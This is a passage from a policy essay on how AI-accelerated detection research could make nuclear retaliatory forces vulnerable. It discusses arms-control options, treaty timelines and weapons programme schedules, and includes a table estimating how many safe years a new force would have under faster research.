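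She proposed three kinds of agreement. States could promise to treat one another's retaliatory forces as a "sanctuary" and not target them. They could make their behaviour more predictable by exchanging information, keeping secure links between leaders, and discussing how to help those forces survive. They could also limit particular technologies or weapons, though she admitted that the history of controlling technology is discouraging.

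An agreement of this kind could cover every leg at once, which few new weapons can do, and would cost much less than another force. But a promise not to target submarines would be hard to verify, since a state could keep a secret list of their positions and break the promise within an hour. Limits on missile interceptors or large fields of underwater sensors would be more useful, because an attacker would need many interceptors or sensors and other states could probably see them. Gottemoeller pointed out that the technology that exposes nuclear forces could also help inspectors verify an agreement.

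Her hope for negotiations depended on the major nuclear states losing their concealment at roughly the same time. She expected them to stay close in the technological race and become equally vulnerable, which would give them a common interest in restraint. This is less likely if one state gets a superintelligence well before the others. That state would have the least reason to accept limits, and the others would have little to offer in exchange.

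She urged the United States not to fall behind in the relevant technologies, but if every state follows this advice, they will all speed up the research that threatens their forces.

Governments would find it easier to agree on a treaty before anyone had a usable breakthrough, although they might also feel less need for one. Even in good conditions, a treaty takes time. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, but it entered into force only in February 2011, almost two years after talks began. The treaty covered missiles, bombers and warheads, which are much easier to inspect than software.

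### Do present forces only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons will mainly give a state time to improve its AI and find better ways to retaliate. An opponent will wait as long as it is unsure that a first strike would work. The state can use the delay to make its forces harder to destroy, which makes the opponent less sure and prolongs the delay. According to the essay, China will probably manage this because it has its own AI industry, but Russia and the smaller nuclear states probably won't.

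A state that doesn't know an opponent has found its submarines may spend the delay building more of them.

The time may also be too short. The next table shows how long several nuclear programmes have taken or should take.

| Programme | Start | First in service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris submarine missile | About 1956 | 1960 | About 4 years |
| China's northern silo fields | 2020 | More than 100 silos probably loaded by 2025 | About 5 years |
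| Small ICBM, as planned in 1983 | 1983 | Early 1990s | About 10 years |
| SLCM-N | 2023, when Congress revived it | 2034 goal | About 11 years |
| Sentinel | 2016 | Early 2030s | About 15 years |

Polaris and the Chinese silos show that states can build new forces much faster than the United States is building Sentinel. But a state may also cancel a system before deploying it, as the United States did with the small ICBM in 1992.

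Nobody knows how much AI will speed up research on finding hidden forces, and the essay gives no figures. Suppose the designers of a new force expect it to stay safe through 40 years of research at the normal pace, counted from the day work on the force begins. A Columbia-class submarine should serve for about that long. Faster research would make the same progress in less time, so the designers could expect fewer than 40 years of safety.

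| Speed of opponent's research | Years until the force is vulnerable | Safe years after a 5-year build | Safe years after a 15-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Twice as fast | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Five times as fast | 8 | 3 | None |
| Ten times as fast | 4 | None | None |

At the tenfold speed in OpenAI's example, the force would be obsolete four years after work on it began, so even a five-year project would finish too late. This calculation assumes that research can keep making the force easier to find, which physics may not allow. It also assumes that AI speeds up the opponent's research but not the defender's construction. If AI made both ten times faster, a 15-year project would take a year and a half and leave two and a half safe years, so the defender would still have to keep replacing its forces.

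This supports the essay's claim that a state without advanced AI would have trouble using the time, at least if the opponent's research became several times faster, but it doesn't show that such a state would lose its deterrent. The essay compares Russia's future with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which could not keep up with the American economy. Yet Russia kept a large nuclear arsenal afterward, and no country attacked it to take advantage of its weakness.

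A state that could not build fast enough would have to rely on what it could change within months, such as decoys, patrol routes and alert levels. Of these, putting missiles on higher alert would work against the widest range of detection breakthroughs, but it would also be the most likely to start a war by mistake.
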